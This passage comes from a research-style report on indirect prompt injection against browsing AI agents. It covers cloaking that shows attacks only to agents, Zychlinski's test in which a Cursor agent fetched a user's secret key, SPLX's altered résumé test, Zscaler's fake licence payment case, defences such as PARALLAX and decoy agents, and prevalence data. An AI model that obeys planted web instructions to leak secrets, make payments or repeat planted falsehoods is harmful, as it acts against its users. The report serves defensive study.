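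In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) could distinguish six agents from people by combining network, request and browser traits. They also found that features meant to disguise agents often made them easier to detect. The details of a disguise have to agree with each other. ChatGPT agent, for example, sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows and Linux keyboard shortcut.

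Behaviour can reveal an agent whose software looks ordinary. In the FP-Agent tests, the agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, whereas people's pointers left a continuous trail. Several agents pasted or filled in a whole text field at once, and those that typed did so much faster and more evenly than people. These signals appear only after the visitor starts to act, so a site can't use them to choose which page to send first. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found network traits more useful at the start of a visit and behaviour more useful later. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria note that a site could switch to a different version partway through the visit.

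These studies aimed to help website owners detect agents, and the researchers knew which agents would visit. An attacker's site on the open web would probably misidentify more visitors, because some would use unfamiliar devices or be other kinds of automated visitors. Missing an agent only loses the attacker a potential victim, but showing the attack to a scanner may put the site's address on a blocklist. A cautious attacker would show the attack only when several signals indicate that the visitor is an agent.

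### The server's choice of page

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the products on an unfamiliar website:

1. The agent requests the page, and the server checks its name, address and connection. The server may also run a script in the browser to collect further traits.
2. If the results match a known agent, the server sends the version that contains the attack. Otherwise it sends the ordinary product page.
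3. The agent reads the page, and the model may follow the planted instruction.
4. The instruction may also tell the agent to finish the summary, so that the user gets a plausible answer.

The two versions can differ only by some added text, or they can be completely different pages. Chen and colleagues found a major news publisher using the same mechanism commercially. It sent AI visitors a page with a bank's sponsored text, which it did not send to ordinary browsers or Google's search crawler. Such agent-only text was rare on the sites they measured.

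### Four reasons why a scanner misses an attack

If a scanner approves a page that later hijacks an agent, cloaking is only one possible explanation:

| Cause | What the scanner receives | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaking | A different page | A phishing site that redirects known scanners to the real company's website | Visiting with the traits of the intended target |
| Content generated for each visit | A version that the agent may never get | A script that shows the phishing content only at random | Checking each visit separately |
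| Content behind a login or action | Only what appears before that step | A private message, or a page behind a fake captcha | Interacting with the page, or checking it in the user's session |
| A wrong verdict | The attack itself | An instruction that resembles an ordinary notice | Judging the text better, or watching what it makes an agent do |

Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. A scanner that passes as an agent still can't read a message in someone's private inbox, and one with access to the inbox may classify the message as harmless. DataSentinel, for example, missed most of MUZZLE's attacks even though it received their text.

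Even if a website treats all visitors alike, it could have an AI system write a new version of its content for each visit, much as LoginTrap's did for every page. The text one scanner recorded would then not match what the next agent reads.

A scanner that blocks a cloaked page has not necessarily received the payload, because it may have blocked the page for its suspicious code or address. Microsoft's filter, for example, blocked some of the fake PayPal sites without reaching the content behind the fake captcha.

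### How many scans would it take?

Suppose each scan has a chance *p* of passing as a target and receiving the attack. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent scans all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one receives the attack is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, the chance that a single scan finds the attack, is 0.05, then 20 scans have about a 64% chance of finding it at least once, and reaching 95% takes 59 scans. If better cloaking lowers *p* to 0.01, 20 scans have only an 18% chance, and reaching 95% takes 299.

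These figures are optimistic because real scans are rarely independent. If 20 scans come from one company's listed addresses, the server may reject all of them for the same reason. Repeating a scan from the same address also doesn't help against packages that show the hidden page only once a day.

A scanner that receives the attack must also detect it. If 20 scans have a 64% chance of receiving the attack, and the detector recognises 32% of attacks, as DataSentinel did, the overall chance of detection is about 21%. This assumes that the detector always gives the same result for the same text, so more scans improve only the chance of receiving the attack.

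If the server sends the attack only to a vendor's own address range, *p* is zero for outside scanners, so they won't find it however many times they scan. The vendor can still scan from its own range, and outsiders may be able to ask the vendor's product to open the page.

Chen and colleagues used this second method when they asked Anthropic's fetcher to retrieve 326 web addresses. It received 77% of the pages that had refused the researchers' own software when that software identified itself as Claude-User. They were studying refusals rather than attacks, but the result shows that many real sites distinguish a vendor's fetcher from other software that uses its name.

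An attacker who shows the attack only to a vendor's IP addresses can't reach agents that visit through users' own connections. These include browser extensions that work in signed-in accounts, which often give an attacker the most to steal. To reach them, the attacker has to show the attack to visitors from home and office IP addresses, and so can't hide it completely from a security company that runs the same extension from one of those addresses.

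### Zychlinski's demonstration

Zychlinski tested the attack on an internal website that appeared to contain documentation for programmers. The server sent ordinary visitors the documentation. When it identified a visitor as an agent, it instead sent a page with instructions to authenticate using a secret key stored on the user's computer. The page also included steps for retrieving the key, which should have made the page more suspicious.

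The visiting agent was Cursor, a tool for writing software. The attack succeeded whether Cursor ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't say how many times he tested each model, and all three have successors, so the result shows only that the attack can work.

The agent could obtain the key because Cursor is a coding tool that can run commands on the computer. A browsing agent without that ability could not have stolen the key, although it might have disclosed information visible in an open account.

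The paper also describes the attack as invisible to conventional security crawlers, and JFrog says that it bypasses traditional security tools, but Zychlinski did not test any scanner. A scanner that received the harmless page would have found no attack there, but the experiment doesn't show how often a real scanner would receive that page. The site was not open to the public, so the experiment also doesn't show how reliably the server could distinguish agents from other visitors.

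### False content without an injection

Cloaking can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the AI security company SPLX, describes two tests with websites that recognised AI products by their declared names.

One site belonged to an invented designer. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI tools received a page accusing her of sabotaging products and behaving unethically. According to SPLX, Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the inconsistency.

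In the other test, Atlas ranked five invented job candidates from their online résumés. For one candidate, the server sent AI visitors a version of her résumé with grander job titles and more leadership experience. She came first with 88 points out of 100. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people would see, she came last with 26.

The résumés in the second set were downloaded files, so the way the model received them also changed. But the other four candidates got the same scores both times, which suggests the altered résumé caused the difference. SPLX doesn't say how often it repeated either test, and it sells protection against such attacks.

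A detector that looks for planted instructions would find little in these pages, because an exaggerated résumé overstates qualifications instead of giving the agent instructions. Someone could spot the manipulation only by comparing both versions or checking the claims elsewhere.

### Scanners that imitate the target

One response to cloaking is to make the scanner look more like the visitor the attacker wants. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, built a scanner that chooses its disguise separately for each suspicious address:

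1. It makes a first visit and records the site's registration details, responses and page structure.
2. It searches a database for similar phishing sites, including visits that reached the phishing page and visits that failed.
3. A language model uses these examples to guess whom the attacker is targeting. It then suggests browser settings, a country and a type of network, such as a home connection in Japan.
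4. The scanner visits again with these settings and passes the page to a phishing detector.

In terms of the formula, PhishParrot raises *p* instead of *n*. The researchers tested it on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025, and it used 91 different disguises. With the best of three detectors, it found 95% of the phishing sites, compared with 62% for a standard scanner that visited from a US data centre. Overall accuracy rose from 58.9% to 92.7%. A scanner that picked a realistic disguise at random reached only 64.4%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right disguise.

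The researchers counted a site as phishing if at least five of the roughly 90 security engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it within a week. A site that evaded nearly all of these engines would have counted as harmless, so the figures may overstate how well PhishParrot handles the best cloaking. The method also needs several hundred examples of successful and failed visits to start.

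PhishParrot imitates people, and Zychlinski suggests imitating agents in the same way. An agent's declared name is easy to copy, but its software traits and behaviour are harder, and the surest way to match them is to run the real product. To find attacks on agents in users' own browsers, a security company could run it from ordinary home connections. Even a perfect imitation would fail if the server accepted only visits from the agent vendor's IP addresses.

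### Decoy agents

Zychlinski also proposes decoy agents, which would visit suspicious sites and raise an alarm if a site tried to make them use or send data they shouldn't. A decoy could hold fake passwords and be signed in to dummy accounts. If it tried to send one of these passwords to an unknown site, the defender would know that something on the page had caused it, however the instructions on the page were worded.

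A defender can send a decoy agent to a suspect page and watch what it does. Judging the agent's behavior instead of the page's wording addresses wrong verdicts. The decoy also addresses cloaking, in which the server hides the attack from scanners, because the server has little to distinguish an ordinary copy of a commercial product from a customer's agent. A vendor could run decoys from its own address range, which outside scanners can't use.

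Zychlinski did not build or test such a system. A single decoy visit could miss an injection that works in only some runs. If each visit independently had a 40% chance of triggering the attack, as with Hossen's note on GPT-5.4, five visits would catch it about 92% of the time. The decoy also needs a suitable task and account, since an instruction to add a collaborator to a software project does nothing if the decoy has no project. A decoy that reacts only to stolen passwords would miss SPLX's false résumé, which changed only the agent's answer.

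### Comparing the agent's page with a person's

Chen and colleagues recommend that AI services also fetch each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This comparison can reveal cloaking without anyone deciding whether the extra text is malicious. It would have exposed both the false résumé and the request for a secret key.

Simply comparing the agent's copy of a page with a browser's copy produces too many false alarms, because advertisements, headlines and timestamps change between visits. When the researchers compared two ordinary browser visits to the same page, they found differences on 7.2% of sites. To correct for this, their system, PARALLAX, fetches the page several times as a browser. It measures how much the agent's copy differs from the most similar browser copy, then subtracts the difference between two browser copies.

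For example, if two browser copies differ by 10% and the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 12%, PARALLAX would treat the remaining two percentage points as normal variation. If the agent's copy differs by 40%, the remaining 30 points are well above the usual threshold of five. A separate count of added words catches short insertions on long pages. In a controlled test, the system found 97% of the differences planted by the researchers, and it raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of real sites.

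The ordinary browser visit has to look ordinary in every way the server checks. If a vendor makes that visit from its own usual address range, a server that identifies agents by address may send the attack both times, and the copies will match. PARALLAX also compares only text, so it would miss an instruction inside an image. On private pages, a second visit without the user's session would show only a login form.

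Invernizzi's team suggested a version of this comparison that needs no second visit. A search engine would add a short digest of the crawled page to each link. The user's browser would compare the digest with the page it received and warn the user if the two differed substantially. News sites change so often that an old digest could cause false alarms.

### Checking the page that the agent receives

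Cloaking can't hide an attack from a check on the agent's own copy of the page, because that copy has to contain the payload for the attack to work. In *Cloaker Catcher*, Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) similarly moved the detection of ordinary cloaking to the user's side, because earlier methods could not detect cloaking based on network addresses.

A browsing agent's detector should sit between the harness and the model. It inspects each page the harness captures, and the model receives the page only if the detector finds nothing wrong. The detector therefore checks the version the website generated for that visit, including anything that appears after a login or a click. It doesn't need to imitate an agent because the website has already responded to a real one.

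The check has to use the captured content, because if the harness sends only the web address to an outside scanner, the scanner makes a new visit and the server can give it a different page. The harness also has to check again whenever the page changes, since a script can add the attack after the first capture. If the model works from screenshots, the detector must be able to read text in images.

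The detector can still be wrong, especially if the attacker spreads the instructions across several pages, as in WebTrap. Each part may look harmless by itself, so to recognise the attack the detector would have to consider what the agent read earlier as well as the current page.

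## How common are attacks on browsing agents compared with phishing and malware?

By every available count, attacks on browsing agents are far rarer than phishing. Organisations that track phishing record millions of attacks a year. A search of 1.2 billion web addresses found planted instructions on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), and few of those instructions were meant to steal anything. Security companies have found some pages designed to make agents pay money or leak data, but they identify no victims in their reports. However, almost nobody can count successful attacks on agents, so the real number is unknown.

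News coverage often runs together four things that need separate counts:

- **Text addressed to AI** includes harmless requests, such as a notice asking AI companies not to copy a page.
- **Malicious instructions** tell an agent to act against its user, for instance by sending money to a stranger.
- **Attempts that reach an agent** require a browsing agent to read the page, which may never happen.
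- **Confirmed losses** require the agent to obey and someone to lose money, data or access as a result.

### Text addressed to AI

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. According to the November 2026 version of the study, the rest were 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

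Site operators had put 81% of these instructions on their own sites, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. An attacker would probably favor comments and replies, which were the best hiding places in the MUZZLE tests. Many of the instructions are also older than products such as Comet and Atlas. About two thirds of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier already contained an instruction then. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that most of the instructions target crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect pages in bulk.

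The team found more examples through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. They then sorted the instructions by purpose. Some had more than one, so the counts for each purpose add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiling the AI's output | 8,894 | Replying with random numbers |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Not using the page for training |
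| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | Including a particular word in a form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Dropping the current task for another |
| Promoting something | 1,521 | Treating the page as the only reliable source |
| Stealing information | 13 | Revealing a secret |

Only four of the 13 attempts at theft asked for secrets such as passwords or keys, while the other nine asked the AI to reveal its developer's instructions. The first row does include some more dangerous items, including 157 commands of the kind that would delete a database if an AI had access to run them.

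Most of these instructions also don't work. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the models received plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Some of the rates for other formats were low because pages were too long for the model to process. The test covered only summaries, so it does not show what an agent with tools would have done.

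Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI away. One page lured AI visitors to a second page that never finished loading.

The malicious cases were crude. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. Other pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google considered unlikely to work. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

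Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

### What these scans miss

Both scans started from known phrases, but some of the most effective attacks in controlled tests contain none of them. The comments in *Mind the Web* looked like notices about the page, and Hossen's note presented an access review as a step that was holding up the work. A phrase search could easily miss a note that gets an agent to approve a stranger's access, and it would also count a joke about random numbers.

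Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login, so the scans exclude private emails, shared documents and most social media, where anyone can post text for agents to read. Google says people have observed prompt injections on social media and plans a separate study. Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since they would also have missed most instructions in other languages, instructions inside images and anything a server shows only to agents.

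### Malicious pages found by security companies

Security companies look for malicious pages specifically, so their cases are more serious. They also sell protection against such pages.

In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks described 13 cases of web pages containing instructions planted for AI systems. In the most elaborate, a scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The company calls this the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review, but also says it knows of no confirmed case where such an attack worked against a system in use. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Of all the planted instructions the company detected, a total it did not publish, 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to trigger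 payments.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages found by the security company Forcepoint. One is the same PayPal page, so adding up the companies' cases would count some of them twice. Another contains instructions for AI assistants to provide a secret key but not to reveal "the flag". Players search for a flag in hacking competitions, so the page may have been part of a puzzle. None of the ten descriptions includes evidence for Sewani's conclusion that every case ends with the AI carrying out a real action.

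According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and suspects that people are sharing tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of instructions. They point out that this does not prove coordination, and some of the repetition could come from people copying jokes.

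Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the clearest example of an attempted fraud. The attacker built a website for a fake programming library and filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for the library would find it. The attacker then used hidden text to tell the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. The attacker also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

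In a test without real money, Zscaler gave the page to an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. A payment of the requested amount would not have proved that the victim was an agent, because the page offered the same licence to human visitors.

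Zscaler's second case was a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the official site. Two of the 26 models classified it as legitimate in some conditions, but none did when they also received the real site. Zscaler reported no victims in this case either.

Other accounts have overstated these findings by reporting them as actual harm. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated OECD database entry that does not represent the OECD's official view, lists the two campaigns Zscaler reported as an incident "resulting in financial losses". AI News wrote that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed this claim to Google's researchers, but Google had examined an archive of pages, which cannot show what any agent did after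 reading them.

### Do popular websites show agents something different?

An archive contains only what each server sent to the archive's crawler, so a page that hides its attack from crawlers would look harmless there. Chen and colleagues used PARALLAX in October 2026 to check whether popular sites treat visitors who identify themselves as AI differently:

1. For each page, PARALLAX made one visit as Chrome, a series of visits under other names such as ChatGPT-User and Claude-User in random order, and a final visit as Chrome. The visits used the same software and network connection, so that a difference could be traced to the name.
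2. It added a third Chrome visit at a random point in the series and analysed it as if it were an agent. Since the site had no reason to treat this visit specially, any difference in it came from ordinary changes to the page.
3. The researchers set the thresholds so that this third visit would trigger an alarm on no more than 1% of sites. They set them using half of the sites and applied them to the other half.
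4. They fetched every flagged page again four or five days later. Of the pages that had been altered for AI visitors, 90% were altered again.

The team started with the 10,000 most popular domains and removed the many that did not host ordinary web pages, along with duplicates such as one search engine's 137 country domains. PARALLAX checked the homepage and up to two other pages on each of the remaining 4,705 sites.

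| Declared visitor | Sites refusing it | Sites sending altered content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third visit) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |

The 4.6% figure for ChatGPT-User is the share of sites that altered their content for it, not the share that attacked it. Slightly more sites did so for Googlebot, and 2.9% did so for an unknown bot. Many of the altered pages were just shorter, or were versions for software that doesn't run scripts. Most refusals came from the large companies that deliver and protect websites, which block visitors that claim a well-known name without proof.

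Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that ordinary browsers did not receive. Two provided documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth was the news publisher that sent AI visitors a bank's sponsored text, which could influence an agent's answer but does not take over the agent. A search for phrases typical of text directed at agents matched 77 sites, 76 of which showed the same text to browsers. Three of the four sites with agent-only text did not match, and the researchers found them only by reading the text.

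Malicious cloaking therefore seems to be very rare on popular sites that recognise agents by name, but this result is little evidence about obscure sites. If malicious cloaking were as common as the planted instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' study, which appeared on about one host in 87,000, a sample of 4,705 sites would contain 0.05 cases on average. The researchers would expect to find none even if thousands existed elsewhere. Attackers also tend to use new websites that are not in popularity rankings. Chen and colleagues tested another 2,047 less popular sites, but these still ranked among the top million.

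PARALLAX also could not visit sites from the IP addresses of OpenAI or other vendors, so it would have missed attacks aimed only at those addresses. The team did run a test with Anthropic's own fetcher, but it covered only a few hundred pages. PARALLAX did not sign in, fill in forms or go through a checkout, so it would have missed sites that recognise agents by their behaviour.

### How much phishing and malware is there?

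The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, counts phishing attacks whether or not anyone falls for them. It observed 3.8 million in 2025, slightly more than the 3.76 million in 2024 (APWG, 2026). The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which compares phishing reports from several feeds, shows about 2.2 million reports from May to July 2026, 43% more than in the previous three months.

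Email providers can also count the attempted attacks that reach them. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft recorded about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise, a type of fraud in which the attacker typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with reported losses totalling $20.877 billion (IC3, 2026). Phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) accounted for 191,561 complaints, more than any other type of crime.

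Phishing is nevertheless missing from the ten types with the largest losses, so the FBI attributed less than $282 million to it. This is partly because a fraud that starts with a phishing email can be recorded under another name, such as business email compromise, which alone cost victims $3 billion according to IC3. Investigations of break-ins at companies give a better idea of phishing's role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers got in through phishing in just over half of the incidents that Cisco Talos investigated between March and June 2026.

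The official figures for malware are less complete. CyberScoop reports that the FBI received more than 3,600 complaints in 2025 about ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. Ransomware victims see the demand, but victims of malware that copies passwords may not notice it and may report only the theft that follows.

The FBI counts scams that use AI but has no separate count of attacks on browsing agents. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) says the FBI's latest report was the first with a section on AI-related scams, which accounted for 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) uses "AI Related" as an extra label for crimes committed with the help of AI, such as a scam that imitates a relative's voice. It has no separate crime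 type for hijacked agents, so a victim would probably file the case as card fraud or a data breach.

The table compares the available figures for agents and phishing.

| What is counted | Attacks on browsing agents | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 13 attempts at theft among 15,387 planted instructions, plus security companies' cases | 3.8 million in 2025 |
| Attempts that reach a target | No public total | 10.7 million business email compromise attempts in one quarter |
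| Reported victims | None in the Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint or Zscaler cases | 191,561 complaints to the FBI in 2025 |

### What the missing data prevents anyone from concluding

These figures show that phishing causes far more recorded harm, but not how risky it is to use an agent. The expected number of times that an agent is hijacked depends on three quantities:

pages read × share of pages with an attack × share of attacks that succeed

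A rough estimate is that one page in 124,000 contains planted instructions, but this counts only openly worded ones, most of which aren't malicious. At that rate, an agent that read 50 random pages a day would come across one about once every seven years on average. Agents don't read pages at random, though, and attackers can target them. The attacker Zscaler described used search results to bring agents to the fake library, and an attacker can also email an inbox that an agent reads. Actual exposure could therefore be many times higher for one user and close to zero for another.

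Laboratory tests measure the third quantity, the success rate of attacks, but the researchers chose the attacks and often chose the weakest available products to test. Multiplying a success rate from one of these tests by the share of archived pages that contain attacks would combine the success rate of the most effective attacks with the frequency of the least effective ones.

The lack of known victims is also hard to interpret. Criminals may have little interest in agents while phishing people still works so well. But successful attacks could also go unrecognised, since neither the user nor the bank may notice anything unusual. Even someone who later finds a strange payment may never connect it to a web page their agent summarised a week before.

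Without incident data, nobody can tell whether losses are rising, or how much money or data a vendor's latest defence has saved its customers. Google's 32% increase is in the number of pages, and successful attacks could have fallen over the same period if agents became harder to hijack.

Vendors can best fill this gap, since they may hold records of what their agents read and did. The most useful figure would be the number of confirmed hijackings per million tasks, separated by product and by whether the agent was signed in to the user's accounts. The FBI could also add a label for crimes in which the victim's own AI made the payment or disclosed the data, although this would count only victims who knew their AI had done this.

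## Which existing security services still work, and where do they stop?

Existing security services still stop the parts of an agent attack that resemble phishing or malware, such as a known phishing address, a fake login page or an infected download. They are much weaker when the attack is ordinary text on an ordinary site. Two other recurring gaps are hijacked agents acting inside sessions that the user opened legitimately, and agents running in a vendor's cloud, where an employer's tools can't monitor them.

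### Email filtering

A mail filter inspects a message's sender, links, attachments and wording, so it could block an instruction that an attacker emails to an agent, but not one that the attacker posts in a comment on a web page.

However, the message may give the filter little to detect. A phisher usually needs a link or attachment and a false identity, but an instruction to an agent can be plain text sent from the attacker's own genuine account. The filter can then judge only the wording, and detectors that had to rely on wording alone missed most of MUZZLE's attacks.

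Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. If attackers sent an account 100 such messages a month, at most about one would get through every ten months. The figure does not cover prompt injection, for which Google built separate defences.

A mail filter also can't help when the agent finds a malicious page through a search, because there is no message to inspect.

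### How Google adapted Workspace

Google Workspace includes Gmail, Docs and Calendar, and its AI assistant, Gemini, can answer questions about their contents. Suppose an attacker emails a planted instruction, and the user asks Gemini to summarise the inbox. Google describes several layers of defence:

1. Gmail's ordinary filter may block the message before it reaches the inbox.
2. When Gemini retrieves the user's emails, classifiers trained on earlier attacks inspect them for malicious instructions. Gemini may then leave out the suspicious message or refuse to answer, and Google warns the user that the content is a security risk.
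3. Google adds reminders around the retrieved text, telling the model to keep to the user's task.
4. Before the answer appears, software removes links that a check based on Safe Browsing finds suspicious. It also refuses to load images from outside addresses, because an attacker can put stolen data in an image's address and receive it when the image loads.
5. Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.

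The fourth layer can prevent a theft even if the model follows the attacker's instruction. The classifiers also have an advantage over web scanners because they inspect the same email text that Gemini will read, so cloaking can't give them a different version.

Google has to keep updating these layers. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports. It generates variations of each attack, retrains the classifiers on some of them and uses the rest for testing. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence.

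Retraining takes time, so Google can also respond to an urgent attack by blocking a text pattern. David C warns against relying on this method because attackers can endlessly rephrase an instruction. Blocking a pattern may still help for a few days against an attack that people are copying word for word.

In Workspace Studio, a tool for automating office tasks, Google also compares the prompt, context and output to detect when the system strays from its task. This could catch an attack whose wording looks harmless.

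Gavish says training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but Google's two posts give no success rates or false alarm rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the layers help. The classifiers also protect only Gemini. If the user opens Gmail with another company's agent, the ordinary mail filter has already checked the messages, but the agent reads them as page text and depends on its own vendor's defences.

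### Address lists and reputable sites

A browser that uses a list of reported addresses, such as Google Safe Browsing, normally checks each address against it, whether a person or an agent opens the page. Many companies also use web filters that block whole categories of site or recently registered domains.

A browser's list of known malicious addresses can interrupt an attack even after the agent has been hijacked. If the fake login page in MUZZLE's password-theft attack had been on the list, the browser could have blocked it even if the model followed the malicious instruction. The list can miss new addresses, such as that of the fake Wells Fargo page in Guardio's test.

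Lists of bad addresses are least useful when the attack is on a reputable site. A malicious comment on Reddit shares its domain with millions of harmless pages, so blocking the whole domain would be excessive. Stolen data can also leave through reputable sites. Comet posted the user's login code on Reddit, and many of the leaks in SOPBench went into Google Forms.

HashJack links are also a problem for filters on a company's network, which receive the address of a legitimate page but not the instruction after the # sign. A mail filter or a tool inside the browser could still read the whole link.

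A company can instead list the few sites an agent may visit and block everything else. This keeps the agent away from fake shops and obscure malicious sites. It works best when strangers can't add content to any permitted site, which rules out webmail, GitHub and most shops with customer reviews. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, Lionel Litty of the browser security company Menlo Security recommends limiting the sites an agent can reach, but adds that "URL filtering alone isn't enough."

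### Link and file scanners

A link scanner opens a page and looks for signs of an attack, such as a copied login form or a malicious script. It may receive a harmless version of the page if the site uses cloaking, and it can't read a private message without the user's session. Even when it receives the real page, a scanner designed to detect phishing may find nothing wrong with a forum thread in which one comment is addressed to an agent.

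File scanners are still useful against malware that an agent downloads. A scanner could have inspected the file from Guardio's fake captcha test just as if a person had downloaded it.

A document that contains only a planted instruction is much harder to catch. When a scanner opens it on an isolated machine, no macro runs and no program starts, so there is no harmful behaviour to observe. The scanner could extract the text and pass it to a prompt injection detector, but it would then miss attacks and raise false alarms as other detectors do.

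### Endpoint protection

Endpoint protection inspects files and running programs, so it can catch malware that an agent downloads and may detect an attack that exploits an out-of-date browser. If the agent can run commands on the computer, endpoint protection can also record which programs the agent starts. It should raise an alarm if an agent asked to book a flight instead runs a script that reads saved passwords.

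A hijacked agent that stays inside the browser, as in the Gitea attack, gives no such warning. The browser is an approved program, and it normally opens pages and submits forms.

Some security companies now sell tools that work inside the browser to fill this gap. Lagonsin (2026), in *Menlo launches browser extension for security teams*, reports that Menlo's new extension records activity in employees' existing browsers, which network and endpoint tools often miss. Menlo profits from this argument, but the gap is real. A tool inside the browser could record that someone changed a project's settings, but it would still need a way to tell whether the user had asked for the change.

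Companies can also control which extensions employees install. This would block the malicious extension in the BragJack attack before it could reach an agent, without needing to recognise an injection.

### Data-loss monitoring

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive information leaving a company. It may search uploads and outgoing emails for card numbers, or stop an employee from copying a confidential document to a USB stick.

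An agent can copy data from one site to another through the model's context, without using the clipboard. But when it submits the data in a form, the browser still sends the data over the network, and DLP that runs in the browser or can decrypt web traffic could inspect it then. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) is therefore only partly right to argue that an agent can do this without causing any of the network, clipboard or download events that DLP monitors.

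A security tool that checks data against known patterns can easily recognise a card number, but it may miss a contract that an agent has summarised in its own words. An attacker could also avoid detection by asking the agent to spell out the card number's digits as words.

Some thefts send none of the stolen data through the company's network. In the Gitea attack, the agent only added the attacker's account to a project, so its request contained no source code. The attacker could then download the code to their own computer, and only the code site would have a record of the download.

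Ordinary use of an agent is also a problem for DLP, because most agents send page contents to their vendor's model. MJ Kaufmann, an instructor at O'Reilly Media, told TechNewsWorld that an AI sidebar can capture whatever is visible in an employee's open tabs, including credentials and confidential documents. A company can block this traffic, but then the agent can't work on those pages. If the company approves the vendor instead, a hijacked agent's traffic goes to the same approved destination as traffic from a normal task.

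### Agents in a vendor's cloud

When an agent runs on an employee's computer, the employer's tools can at least inspect the device and its connections. With a cloud agent, the employee's device only sends the request and receives the result.

When the agent runs in the vendor's data centre, the company's web filter records a connection to the vendor but not the sites the agent visits. Endpoint protection detects only an ordinary browser tab or app. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools may be able to inspect what the employee types or uploads, but they can't inspect a form the agent submits. If a planted comment hijacks the agent, none of these tools receives the comment or the agent's response to it.

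This separation protects the employee's device, because a malicious file the agent downloads ends up on the vendor's computer. It does little to protect online accounts, because once the employee has signed the agent in to a service, the agent can leak data from that service without touching the device.

The employer still controls access to its own accounts. Many company login systems can block devices the company doesn't manage, which would normally keep out a vendor's cloud browser. The company's services may also record sign-ins from unfamiliar data centres. For an employee's personal accounts, or services without these controls, the vendor and the website hold the useful records. To investigate attacks on those accounts, the employer needs the vendor's logs of what the agent read and did.

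### Why passkeys resist fake login pages

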